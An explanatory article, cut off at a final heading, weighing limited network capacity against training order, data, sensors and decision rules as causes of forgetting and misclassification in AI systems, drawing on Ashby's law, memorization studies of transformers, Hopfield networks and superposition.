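# Limited network capacity, forgetting and misclassification in deployed AI systems

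## The argument and how it can be tested

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples. Cars use them to label what their cameras and laser scanners pick up, and chatbots run on very large ones trained on text. When engineers train a network on something new, it may suddenly lose a skill it had before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network may also misclassify an input, for instance by labelling a person as vegetation.

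One explanation for both forgetting and misclassification is limited network capacity, meaning how much a network of a given size can store or represent. The argument is that the network's size is fixed while new situations keep arising, so representations of different things eventually have to share the same space and interfere with each other. Other possible causes are the order of training, the data, the sensors, or the design of the system around the network. The cause matters because a larger network may fix a shortage of capacity but won't fix errors caused by a dirty camera.

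### How a network learns and labels

A network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences the next. The weights, plus a few similar numbers, are the network's parameters. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains, the weights start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until inputs produce useful outputs. In the usual method, called the gradient update, the training program runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output is, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. It then repeats this with the next example, often millions of times.

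In a car, the perception network turns sensor data into labelled objects. It scores each object against a fixed list of classes, such as pedestrian, vehicle or vegetation, and a decision rule turns the scores into a label. The rule may pick the class with the highest score, or accept any class that scores above a threshold.

A toy network with two weights shows how learning one thing can damage another. The network scores roadside objects for being a pedestrian. Its first input is 1 if the object is tall and upright, its second is 1 if the object has legs, and the score is the sum of each input times its weight. A pedestrian is (1, 1) and should score 1. A tree is (1, 0) and should score 0. Both weights start at zero. Gradient updates on pedestrians alone raise each weight to 0.5, so the pedestrian scores 1. The network is then trained on trees alone. The tree scores 0.5, which is too high,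 and because a tree activates only the first input, only the first weight changes, falling to 0. The tree's score is now correct, but the pedestrian's has dropped from 1 to 0.5. If the car reports a pedestrian only when the score is at least 0.6, it will miss this one.

Yet the weights 0 and 1 would have given both objects the right score, and training that alternates between pedestrians and trees reaches those weights. The toy model forgot one object even though it had enough capacity for both. Without the legs weight, the pedestrian and the tree get the same score whatever value the remaining weight takes, so the best compromise is 0.5 for each, and no order of training can fix that. Much of the dispute over capacity is about which of these two situations a real network is in.

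### The argument in steps

1. A network has a finite number of parameters, and each can hold only so much information.
2. The situations it meets in training and in operation are far more various than that: people of every size, posture and clothing, in every light, beside every kind of tree.
3. The network therefore cannot keep separate parameters for each situation, and different situations share them.
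4. Sharing causes interference, which is damage to what the network has learned about one thing because the same parameters or internal directions (patterns of activity across many units) serve another.
5. Interference shows up as forgetting or misclassification. A car takes a pedestrian at the edge of the road for a roadside tree and drives on.

The example of the pedestrian and the tree is hypothetical. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International quotes a researcher on the reverse mistake, in which a car's laser scanner may take an oddly shaped tree for a pedestrian from a distance, until the car gets close enough for the class to become clear. In that example, the label changes because the car gets a better view, while the network stays the same.

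Step 1 is hard to dispute, and researchers have measured the limit in bits per parameter. The "therefore" in step 3 is weak, because networks share parameters even when they have room to spare. Sharing is how they generalise, as when the toy network applies what it learned about legs from one pedestrian to the next. So shared parameters are not evidence that a network ran out of space. Step 4 is also too strong, since sharing can help. Yingbin Liang, a professor at Ohio State University, describes in Communications of the ACM how skills learned later can strengthen earlier ones instead of erasing them.

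That article, by the science writer Sandrine Ceurstemont, also contains a milder and probably more defensible version of the capacity claim. A model can retain only a limited amount of information, and increasing its capacity can help it avoid forgetting but makes training more complex. The article treats capacity as one of several contributors. The five-step argument depends on a stronger claim, that a shortage of capacity forces the sharing and that this forced sharing causes the damage.

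### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The oldest general form of the premise comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and was set out by the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby's basic quantity is variety, the number of different things that someone can tell apart, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. Variety therefore depends on the observer. In one of his exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex, so he sees 3 bits of variety. His wife can tell only their sex, so she sees 1 bit. Working together, they see 4 bits.

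Ashby derives the law from a game. One player, D (for disturbance), picks a row of a table. The other, R (for regulator), sees the choice and picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome, and R tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. If no column contains the same outcome twice, R has to switch columns every time D switches rows to hold the outcome steady, and once R has used every column, a new outcome must appear. With nine rows and three columns, R cannot get below 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. Measured in bits, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

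A second proof uses entropies, which measure uncertainty and take into account how often each possibility occurs. Write H(D), H(R) and H(E) for the uncertainty about disturbance, response and outcome, and H(R|D) for what remains uncertain about the response to someone who knows the disturbance. The no-repeats condition becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). Then

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

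and so H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). The bound is lowest when the disturbance fully determines the response, which makes H(R|D) zero and leaves

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

Ashby gives the example of a press photographer who faces twenty subjects that differ in distance and lighting. The photographer cannot get uniformly good negatives from a camera with fewer than twenty settings.

The strict inequality holds only if no column repeats an outcome, and in driving the columns repeat outcomes constantly. Ashby covers this case too: if each outcome occurs k times within its column, the bound drops by log₂ k. The argument therefore doesn't prove that no finite network can cope with an open world. The blog post *There is no escape from Ashby’s Law* comes close to reading it that way when it calls for a control system able to model every possible state of the thing it controls.

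A car that can either brake or continue might encounter eight roadside objects, four of them people (an adult, a child, a cyclist, a wheelchair user) and four not (a tree, a hedge, a bush, a lamp post). Braking is right for the people but needless for the other four, while continuing is right for those four but causes a collision with the people. Each response leads to each of its two outcomes four times, so the bound is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 bits, and two responses are enough to make every outcome safe. The car needs only one bit to choose between them, whether the object is a person. Mistaking a hedge for a bush doesn't change the right response. Only distinctions that matter for action count under the law, whereas step 2 of the argument tends to include every difference in the input.

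Another gap between the law and the argument about parameters is that the law limits what passes from sensor to action during operation, while the argument is about what weights can store. In Ashby's formulation, a regulator R's capacity "cannot exceed R's capacity as a channel of communication". Connecting the two requires showing that the necessary distinctions take up more bits than the weights hold, which depends on how regular the world is. In Ashby's example of regularity, four short rules (even times even is even, and so on) are enough to determine whether any of the infinitely many products of whole numbers is odd or even. He also points out that the law does not depend on experiment, since it describes what arrangements a table allows. The law cannot show whether a particular perception network is too small.

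### Three failures that the argument runs together

Step 5 covers failures that need different evidence. The best known is losing an old skill after new training. *Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (2023) describes a typical hypothetical case, in which an engineer regularly updates a car's object detector. While improving it for roundabouts, she learns from a colleague that her new versions persistently miss pedestrians. Robert French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes a more drastic early case from the laboratory. A network that had mastered the "ones" addition facts began training on the "twos". Its correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after ten, and to none by trial 15.

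Driving models can also lose knowledge in this way. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) studied vision-language models that were trained on general images and text, then fine-tuned (trained further) for driving. It attributes overlooked obstacles in rare scenes to knowledge lost during fine-tuning. Showing that a model has forgotten something requires a version from before the update that did better. A model whose weights stay fixed while the car drives cannot forget anything on the road, even in unfamiliar conditions.

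A network may also never have retained the rare case at all. Driving has a long tail of situations that are each rare but together common, such as a person in a costume or a child half behind a bin. Each such case yields only a handful of updates, and in between, the common cases change the same weights in other directions thousands of times, so the network may not have had the rare case right at any point in training. Alice's colleague would find nothing by comparing versions, since the older one failed too. People often call this forgetting, but restoring an old version wouldn't fix it.

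A network can also confuse objects during use, when no training is taking place. In 2018 Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* described researchers who pasted an elephant into a picture of a room. In some trials the network then labelled a chair as a couch, or overlooked a row of books that it had detected before, even when the elephant was far from these objects. The weights stayed the same throughout, and the earlier detection shows that the network could recognise the books, so forgetting cannot explain the errors. Interference still could, because two objects in one scene may disturb each other through internal directions that they share.

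### Rival explanations and their tests

Suppose a car labels a pedestrian as a tree. At least six explanations are possible, and each predicts a different result when engineers change only one thing.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Train a larger network on the same data in the same order | The error shrinks or disappears |
| Training order | Train the same network on old and new data mixed together (joint training) | The network learns both |
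| Missing data | Compare errors on training data and new data, then add examples of the rare case | Few errors on training data, many on new data, and the added examples help |
| Ambiguous sensor input | Show people the same sensor data, or fit a better sensor | People cannot tell either, and the better sensor helps where a larger network did not |
| Decision rule | Change the threshold and leave the weights alone | The right label comes back |
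| System design | Compare the network's labels with what the vehicle did | The label was right and the car still failed |

This is ordinary experimental method, and Bell and Lawrence (2021) argue for applying it to forgetting through controlled experiments on small networks, much as psychologists apply it to animals. Engineers in the car industry have studied their detectors in a similar way. *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that researchers had done little systematic study of what limits networks that score well on standard test sets.

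Enlarging the network is the most direct way to test whether limited capacity causes forgetting, and there is evidence that it does. According to *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024), the older models that showed a trade-off between remembering single episodes and learning general rules had limited capacity, and the trade-off is not inherent to learning. The newsletter essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that larger models show substantially less interference. It adds that in wider networks, the updates for different tasks change fewer weights and point in less conflicting directions. A larger network may therefore forget less because its updates conflict less often, even if the smaller one had enough capacity.

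*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) goes further and argues that forgetting is not a matter of capacity. In its comparison, a HyperNetwork with fewer than 100,000 parameters did better than a system with 2.7 million. A HyperNetwork is a design in which one network generates the weights of another for each task. The paper attributes the result to the context signal, the information about which task is at hand. Methods forgot a lot when this signal had no influence on their working parameters, and forgot nothing when it had a strong influence. But these systems differ in design as well as size. The comparison shows that a large network can forget badly and a small one can avoid it, but not that size makes no difference within one design.

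Joint training gets around this problem because the network stays the same. If it learns both tasks from mixed data, it has the capacity for both. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) uses this reasoning to rule out limited capacity in its basic example. The reasoning applies only to the tasks in the mixture, so a network with room for two tasks may still be saturated, with no spare capacity, after twenty. Task order can also matter beyond the distinction between old and new tasks. In the work described in Communications of the ACM, Liang, her colleague Ness Shroff and others found that a simple linear model forgot less when it was trained on dissimilar tasks first and similar ones later.

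Error on the training data is easy to check and helps distinguish limited capacity from missing data. A network that labels nearly all its training pedestrians correctly had enough capacity for those pedestrians, so if it fails on new ones, the training data probably did not cover them. If it also gets the training examples wrong, it may lack capacity, but wrong labels, unreadable images, or stopping training too early could also be the cause. After data is added, performance on other cases needs checking too. If extra examples of people beside trees fix that case but the network gets worse at recognizing cyclists, it may have traded one for the other, and limited capacity is again a possible cause.

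Ambiguous input can cause the same errors as a shortage of parameters. The toy network without its legs weight gave pedestrian and tree the same score. A network with a billion weights would do the same if its camera were too blurred to resolve legs. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* treats this loss of input detail as a restriction on the channel into the regulator, and gives the example of a driver whose windscreen is obscured by rain.

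The threshold test can also mislead when used alone. In the toy example, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 restores detection of the pedestrian without changing any weights, and the tree, which scores 0, causes no false alarm. Both interference and the decision rule contributed to the original error. Training on trees alone had weakened the network's distinction between the two and lowered the pedestrian's score to 0.5, which then fell below the 0.6 threshold. An engineer who ran only one of the tests would have missed one of the causes.

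## How much a network can store: transformers trained on random data

The first step of the argument is that each parameter can hold a limited amount of information, and researchers have been estimating that limit since the perceptron. A perceptron is a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and answers yes if the sum passes a threshold. With two inputs, it has three parameters: two weights and a threshold. It can reproduce all 2³ = 8 ways of labelling three points on a plane yes or no, provided the points are not all on one line, so it can store 3 bits, or one per parameter. With four points, it can reproduce only 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The physicist David MacKay allowed for some failures and put the capacity of large perceptrons at 2 bits per parameter, the point at which they can reproduce half of all labellings.

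These counts cover only the labels, because the perceptron receives the points as input and its weights don't need to store them. In *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks*, Friedland, Metere and Krell (2018) based their rules for choosing a network's size on the one-bit figure. They also interpreted catastrophic forgetting as "simply a capacity overflow". If they are right, a network should start to forget only when the old and new material together exceed what it can hold. Testing this requires a capacity figure for modern networks.

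### Measuring storage with random data

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary text is a poor test of its memory because a model that completes a sum correctly may have either stored that sum or learned to add. Morris and colleagues therefore trained transformers on tokens drawn at random. Earlier tokens in such a sequence don't help predict the next one, so a model that predicts its training data better than chance must have stored some of it.

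Their vocabulary had 2,048 tokens, which makes each random token worth log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens worth 704 bits. With the trained model's help, the same sequence takes fewer bits to write down, since a token that the model gives probability p needs only −log₂ p bits. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, that token needs 1 bit, and the model has supplied the other 10. For N sequences of S tokens from a vocabulary of V,

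bits stored = N · S · log₂ V − (total of −log₂ p over all tokens).

Morris and colleagues trained models of each size on larger and larger random datasets and took the highest total stored as that size's capacity. They trained hundreds of transformers and checked their predictions on models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity figure comes from small models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. In one series that shows the limit clearly, they trained a network with roughly 670,000 parameters on 4,096 random sequences, changing only the length of the sequences between runs.

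| Tokens per sequence | Bits in the data | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 million | 0.17 million |
| 32 | 1.44 million | 1.44 million |
| 64 | 2.88 million | 2.29 million |
| 256 | 11.53 million | 2.44 million |

The network stored nearly all of its training data until the data exceeded its capacity. With more data, the amount stored stayed near 2.4 million bits, or about 3.5 bits per parameter. Across all designs, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision increased the average by only 9%. Morris and colleagues give 3.6 as their overall estimate. These are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that would store the most.

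The evidence for larger models is indirect. Morris and colleagues used their capacity estimate to predict how well an observer could tell, from a model's error on a text, whether the model had trained on that text. A score of 0.5 means guessing. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on three dataset sizes and measured 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

### Why other measurements come out lower

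Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter. They invented up to 10 million people and gave each a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Each person's details, excluding the name, came to 47.6 bits. A program turned these details into biographies with many different wordings, and Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the tokens that carried a fact. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

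*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a still lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, for small two-layer transformers trained to learn one random label for each four-token sequence.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of facts and searched for the smallest transformer that could memorize them all. Each fact had the form (Paris, capital of, France), with the connections drawn at random, and the network had to give the correct third item. A one-layer network with a width of 19, meaning it represents each token with 19 numbers, was enough for 49,920 facts, which contain 700,000 bits of information. It had 4,617 parameters in its layer and about 316,000 in its embedding table, which stores 19 numbers for each name and relation. That is 2.18 bits per parameter across the whole network. Without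 the table it would be 152 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table.

Basareh and colleagues emphasize that the required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and they suggest that language models may know far more than earlier estimates implied. But the table grew in proportion to the number of names, and with all parameters counted, the six largest datasets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. When they kept the number of facts at 9,216 and shrank the vocabulary 48-fold, the table got smaller but the network needed more parameters elsewhere, and the necessary width rose from 6 to 45. The network stored about 2.2 bits per parameter before the cut and 1.8 after it.

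| Study | Material | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | Any improvement on chance, at every token | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Improvement on tokens that carry facts | 2, or 1 after 100 presentations |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random three-part facts | Right answers to every fact in the set | 2.0 to 2.2 for larger sets |
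| Song and Ye | Random labels for four-token sequences | Improvement on the label alone | 0.8 |

The estimates differ partly because the studies score networks differently. Morris and colleagues credit a network with 10 of a token's 11 bits if it has narrowed the token down to two candidates out of 2,048, whereas Basareh and colleagues count a run as failed if the network gets a single answer wrong. Networks trained on the biographies must also learn English sentence structure, which uses parameters without adding to the score.

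Training explains another part of the difference between the results. Basareh and colleagues presented each fact up to 40,000 times and tuned many settings for each dataset. When they tuned only two of these settings, the networks had to be much wider to memorize the same facts. Song and Ye also asked for one answer per input but got 0.8 bits, compared with about 2 for Basareh and colleagues, possibly because Song and Ye used one fixed training procedure for all sizes.

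Junk training data can also sharply reduce how many useful facts a network stores, even if its size stays the same. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text, so that only one training token in eight came from a useful biography. With 100 presentations of each useful fact, the networks stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 presentations, they came within a factor of 1.3 of that junk-free result. Putting a special marker in front of the useful texts also cut the loss at 100 presentations from twentyfold to twofold. An engineer who saw only the missing facts could easily have concluded that the network was too small.

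*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) takes a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from this research and looks for its effects in real language models. Li tested 93 models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions, many of them about obscure facts. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although reasoning skill per parameter has improved quickly. Li's explanation is that a skill can be compressed into a compact rule, whereas picking an institution's founding year out of 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits in any model. The correlation isn't proof, since larger models have often trained on more text as well. But the distinction between skills and facts matters for a car, because recognizing people is mostly a skill. Only the exceptions that follow no rule would have to be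 stored one by one, like founding years.

### What a vision network has to hold

If 2 bits per parameter also applied to a perception network, one with 25 million parameters could store about 50 million bits. That is about the size of one uncompressed colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 24 bits per pixel. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces that much data every 33 milliseconds.

But the weights don't have to hold frames, for the same reason that a perceptron's weights don't have to hold its points. They have to hold the connection between picture and label. ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A label costs log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10, so all of them together cost

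1,281,167 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 12.8 million bits,

a quarter of what the network could hold. The pictures, scaled to 299 by 299 pixels, come to 2.7 trillion bits, about 55,000 times its capacity. If the network only had to say whether each picture contained a person, the labels would cost at most 1.3 million bits.

The mismatch in step 2 of the argument is therefore very large if we count all the raw input, but it may disappear if we count only the distinctions the task needs. The same difference between the two counts applies to action under Ashby's law.

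Using a language-model figure for vision is an assumption. All the measurements so far come from transformers processing tokens. Many image networks apply the same small sets of weights across the whole picture, so they may store information at a different rate. An older experiment avoids this assumption by testing directly whether image networks could hold all their labels.

In 2016, a common explanation for why networks did well on new images was that their design, or constraints added during training, kept them from memorizing. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, by replacing every label with a random one. A network with 1.65 million parameters learned all 50,000 random labels, but scored 9.8% on new images, about the same as guessing. The same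 network scored about 86% on new images when it was trained on the true labels without any added constraints.

The result nearly carried over to ImageNet, where a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels. It scored 0.11% on new images, compared with 0.1% for guessing. To get that many training labels right, the network must have stored roughly 12 million bits of noise in its weights. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted their training settings for the random labels.

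*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) retells the experiment and explains that a network effectively limited to simple rules should have failed to fit the random labels during training. Instead, the same design could both memorize random labels and learn general patterns from real ones. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, a single network did both. It fitted all the labels, and its accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of random labels rose.

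The experiment shows that these networks had room for their training labels, but not how much they could store at most. The CIFAR10 labels amount to only 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bit per parameter, and nothing suggests that the network was full, so the experiment can't confirm the 2-bit figure for vision. The label count also doesn't measure how many bits the task itself requires. A car needs a rule that works for pedestrians who were in none of its training images, and memorized labels don't provide one. Such a rule might take far fewer bits than the list of labels, as Ashby's four rules for odd and even products do, or it might take more, if cars keep meeting exceptions that the training images did not contain.

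### What a full network does with real text

Language models can be trained on far more raw data than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, so the text was almost 2,000 times its capacity. It could not have memorized most of its training text, yet models of this kind write fluently about it.

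Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with text from the web, comparing each small model with a reference model trained on much more text. They treated what both models predicted well as general knowledge and counted as memorized only what the small model predicted better. As the training set grew, memorization rose until the small model's capacity was full, then fell. Error on new text rose as the amount of data approached that capacity and began to drop quickly once the data exceeded it. One theory, they write, is that a full model is "forced to share information between datapoints", which leads to generalization.

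This contradicts step 4 of the argument, which treats forced sharing as the source of damage. When the models ran out of space, they became better at text they had never seen. A sentence pattern shared by a thousand documents takes less space to store than a thousand separate memories.

A network can also generalize without being full. The CIFAR10 network did so with true labels, and Song and Ye tested this with division modulo a prime number, a kind of clock arithmetic. Their transformers trained on half of all possible problems and were tested on the other half. With the prime 113, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits, which would fill 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. Networks slightly smaller than that already answered nearly all the unseen problems, so the rule must take less space than the list of answers. Somewhat larger networks, which had room for the whole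 list, also learned the rule without memorizing the answers first. Networks consistently memorized first and generalized later only above a still larger size. Song and Ye attribute the difference to speed, because larger networks memorize faster and, above some size, memorize the answers sooner than they learn the rule.

The web-text models gained general knowledge but retained less detail from individual texts. When the training set was very small, they could continue every training text word for word from its first 32 tokens. With a large training set, they did so no more often than for text they had never seen, and the few passages they had memorized were mostly those with rare words, such as Japanese sentences in a mainly English collection. All the texts were in the training mix from start to finish, so the order of training did not cause this loss, whereas it can cause loss when a saturated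 language model learns new material. A phone number that occurs once fits no pattern, so a saturated network can store it only by losing other information.

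## What happens past the limit: overloaded memories and shared features

The Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, loses all its stored patterns when it is overloaded. It fits the capacity argument almost exactly, because all its patterns share all its weights and a short calculation shows how much they interfere. Present-day networks share space more loosely and fail differently. When a saturated language model stores one more phone number, it loses some other detail but keeps working.

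### How a Hopfield network stores patterns

The network has N units, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and every unit has a connection to every other. A pattern is one setting of all the units, such as the black and white pixels of a small picture. Write xᵢ(a) for the value of unit i in pattern a. To store P patterns, the network sets the weight between units i and j to

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) · [sum over all P patterns of xᵢ(a) · xⱼ(a)].

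Each pattern raises the weight between two units if they have the same value and lowers it if they differ.

To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy and updates its units one at a time. Each unit adds up the values of the other units, each multiplied by its weight, and is set to +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The updates continue until no unit changes. *Learning About Learning* (Caprioti, Haas and colleagues, 2026), a guide for physics students, gives the example of 100 units that store the letters H and X and restore either one from a noisy copy.

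Recall works only if a stored pattern stays put once the network has reached it. Suppose the units show pattern b exactly. Putting the weights into the sum gives

input to unit i = xᵢ(b) + [sum over the other patterns of xᵢ(a) · overlap(a, b)].

The overlap of two patterns is the average of xⱼ(a) · xⱼ(b) over all units. It is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns that agree at half the units. The term xᵢ(b) is the correct value, and the rest, called crosstalk, is interference from the other patterns. A unit switches to the wrong value if the crosstalk has the opposite sign to the correct value and a magnitude greater than 1.

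*Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) explains that when patterns are random and units have no connections to themselves, the crosstalk behaves like a sum of (P − 1)(N − 1) independent terms, each +1 or −1, divided by N. Its average is zero and its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is about √(P/N).

With N = 1,000 units and P = 50 patterns, the standard deviation of the crosstalk is √0.05, or 0.22. Crosstalk flips a unit only if it is about 4.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which has a probability of about 4 in a million. The 50 patterns contain 50,000 unit values, so on average only 0.2 of them would be unstable.

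### The collapse at 0.138N

With 138 patterns in the same network, the standard deviation rises to 0.37 and the chance of a wrong switch to about 0.4%, or only three or four units per pattern. But each wrong unit also feeds into the sums of all the others, where it weakens the right answer and adds noise. The errors stay few up to a limit of about 0.138N patterns, but Caprioti and colleagues explain that beyond it a single flip can set off an avalanche of errors that ruins the whole recall.

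In *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, Zenke and Laborieux (2024) credit the figure to a 1985 calculation by Amit and colleagues. They compare the collapse to a magnet losing its magnetism when heated past a critical temperature. The network can no longer recall any of its patterns, including those it recalled perfectly before the last few were stored.

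Training order cannot be the cause, because each weight is a sum over the patterns and is the same in any order. Enlarging the network does help, since 200 random patterns exceed the limit for 1,000 units but are well within it for 2,000.

The limit depends on the learning rule as well as the network's size. At 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each, the network holds 138,000 bits in roughly 500,000 separate weights, or 0.28 bits per weight. MacKay's figure for large perceptrons was 2 bits per weight, and Morris and colleagues measured about 3.5 in transformers. The Hopfield rule leaves much of the network's capacity unused because it adds patterns together without checking whether the network can still recall them.

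### Similar patterns blur long before the memory is full

The figure of 0.138N is for unrelated patterns. According to *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017), such fixed limits are often wrong for a particular set of patterns, because crosstalk depends on how similar the patterns are. The paper proposes measuring crosstalk as patterns arrive and stopping storage before the network loses any of them.

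Suppose that 48 of the 50 patterns in the 1,000-unit network are unrelated, while the other two, pedestrian and tree, have an overlap of 0.6, which means they agree at 800 units and differ at 200. When the network shows the pedestrian, the tree pattern adds 0.6 times its value at each unit to that unit's input. This supports the correct value where the patterns agree, but reduces the margin from 1 to 0.4 where they differ.

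The 48 unrelated patterns still produce crosstalk with a standard deviation of 0.22, which exceeds a margin of 0.4 about 3.4% of the time, so about seven of the 200 units take the tree's value. When all the patterns were unrelated, the chance was a few in a million.

| Overlap of the two patterns | Units where they differ | Margin at those units | Chance of a wrong switch | Expected wrong units |
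|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1.0 | a few in a million | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 350 | 0.7 | 0.07% | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 0.4 | 3.4% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.2 | 18% | 18 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.1 | 32% | 16 |

These errors are from the first update only. At an overlap of 0.6, the result still looks much more like the pedestrian than the tree. At 0.9, about a third of the units that distinguish the two switch to the tree's value immediately, and each switch strengthens the tree's influence on the rest. This happens even though the memory holds little more than a third of the 138 patterns it can store.

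So a network can confuse two similar things while it has plenty of room for unrelated ones. This partly supports the capacity argument, since a larger network would make fewer of these errors. With 4,000 units and the same overlap of 0.6, the chance of a wrong switch falls from 3.4% to about 1 in 8,000.

A better storage rule would also help, without extra units. For correlated patterns, Caprioti and colleagues recommend the pseudoinverse method, which calculates the weights from all the patterns at once and cancels the crosstalk between them. With it, the original 1,000 units could hold the pedestrian and the tree without error, as long as no pattern is an exact combination of the others. But all the patterns must be available for the calculation, much as joint training needs the old data.

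### Overwriting old patterns prevents the collapse

A Hopfield network that keeps storing new patterns will eventually exceed its capacity unless it gradually forgets the old ones. One way to make it forget is to shrink all the weights slightly before adding each new pattern.

Suppose the 1,000-unit network shrinks its existing weights by 1% each time it stores a new pattern. The newest pattern then has a strength of 1, the one before it 0.99, and the one before that 0.98. However many patterns the network stores, the crosstalk never exceeds what about 50 full-strength patterns would cause, so its standard deviation stays near 0.22. A pattern stored 50 steps ago has a strength of 0.6, which is 2.7 times the standard deviation, the same ratio as in an ordinary Hopfield network at its limit. The network can therefore still recall roughly the latest 50 patterns, while older ones fade one after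 another.

Fading reduces capacity: without it, the network could hold 138 memories. *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) describes the same trade-off across this class of models, known as palimpsests after parchment that scribes scraped clean and reused. The paper's own model has about a fifth of the capacity of the one it uses for comparison. Fading also happens regardless of a memory's importance, so a car with such a memory would lose a rare hazard because it hadn't met one recently.

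Zenke and Laborieux warn that these results have caused confusion about the term "catastrophic forgetting". In work on Hopfield networks, it often means that the entire memory collapses from overload. In networks trained by gradient updates, it means that new learning quickly overwrites old learning, a process that prevents collapse in a Hopfield network. The 0.138N limit is therefore not evidence that a network trained by gradient updates forgets because it has run out of capacity.

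### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a modern network represents its input as a list of m numbers, or a point in a space of m dimensions. Researchers often find that a feature, meaning a property of the input such as a dog's floppy ear or a text being in French, corresponds to a direction in that space. At most m directions can all be perpendicular to each other. When a layer represents more than m features, which is called superposition, some of their directions have to overlap, so the presence of one feature partly activates others.

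*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover all five. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

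The pentagon shows how interference produces a wrong answer. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while all others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, its two neighbours register 0.31 and the remaining two register −0.81. The network's last step, a ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Subtracting a small constant before this step removes the false 0.31s as well.

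But if two features that aren't neighbours are present, each registers only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them registers 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The network then detects the absent feature and misses both of the present ones. When each feature is independently present in 10% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 8% of inputs. The network can therefore represent five features instead of two, with occasional errors of this kind.

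In larger spaces, even random directions overlap very little. A direction of length 1 in m dimensions has m coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so each square averages 1/m. Its overlap with any other direction is its coordinate along that direction, so two random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m and a typical overlap of about 1/√m, which is 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which builds artificial features to test tools that search for real ones, reports that random directions in wide models are already nearly perpendicular.

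If 50 other features are present at strength 1 in a layer of 1,000 dimensions, their combined interference has a standard deviation of √(50/1,000), or 0.22. This is the same as in the Hopfield network with 50 patterns, but there every stored pattern interferes with every recall, whereas in a layer with superposition only the features present in the current input interfere. The layer could therefore have directions for 100,000 features without more interference, as long as no more than about 50 were present at once.

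### What width buys

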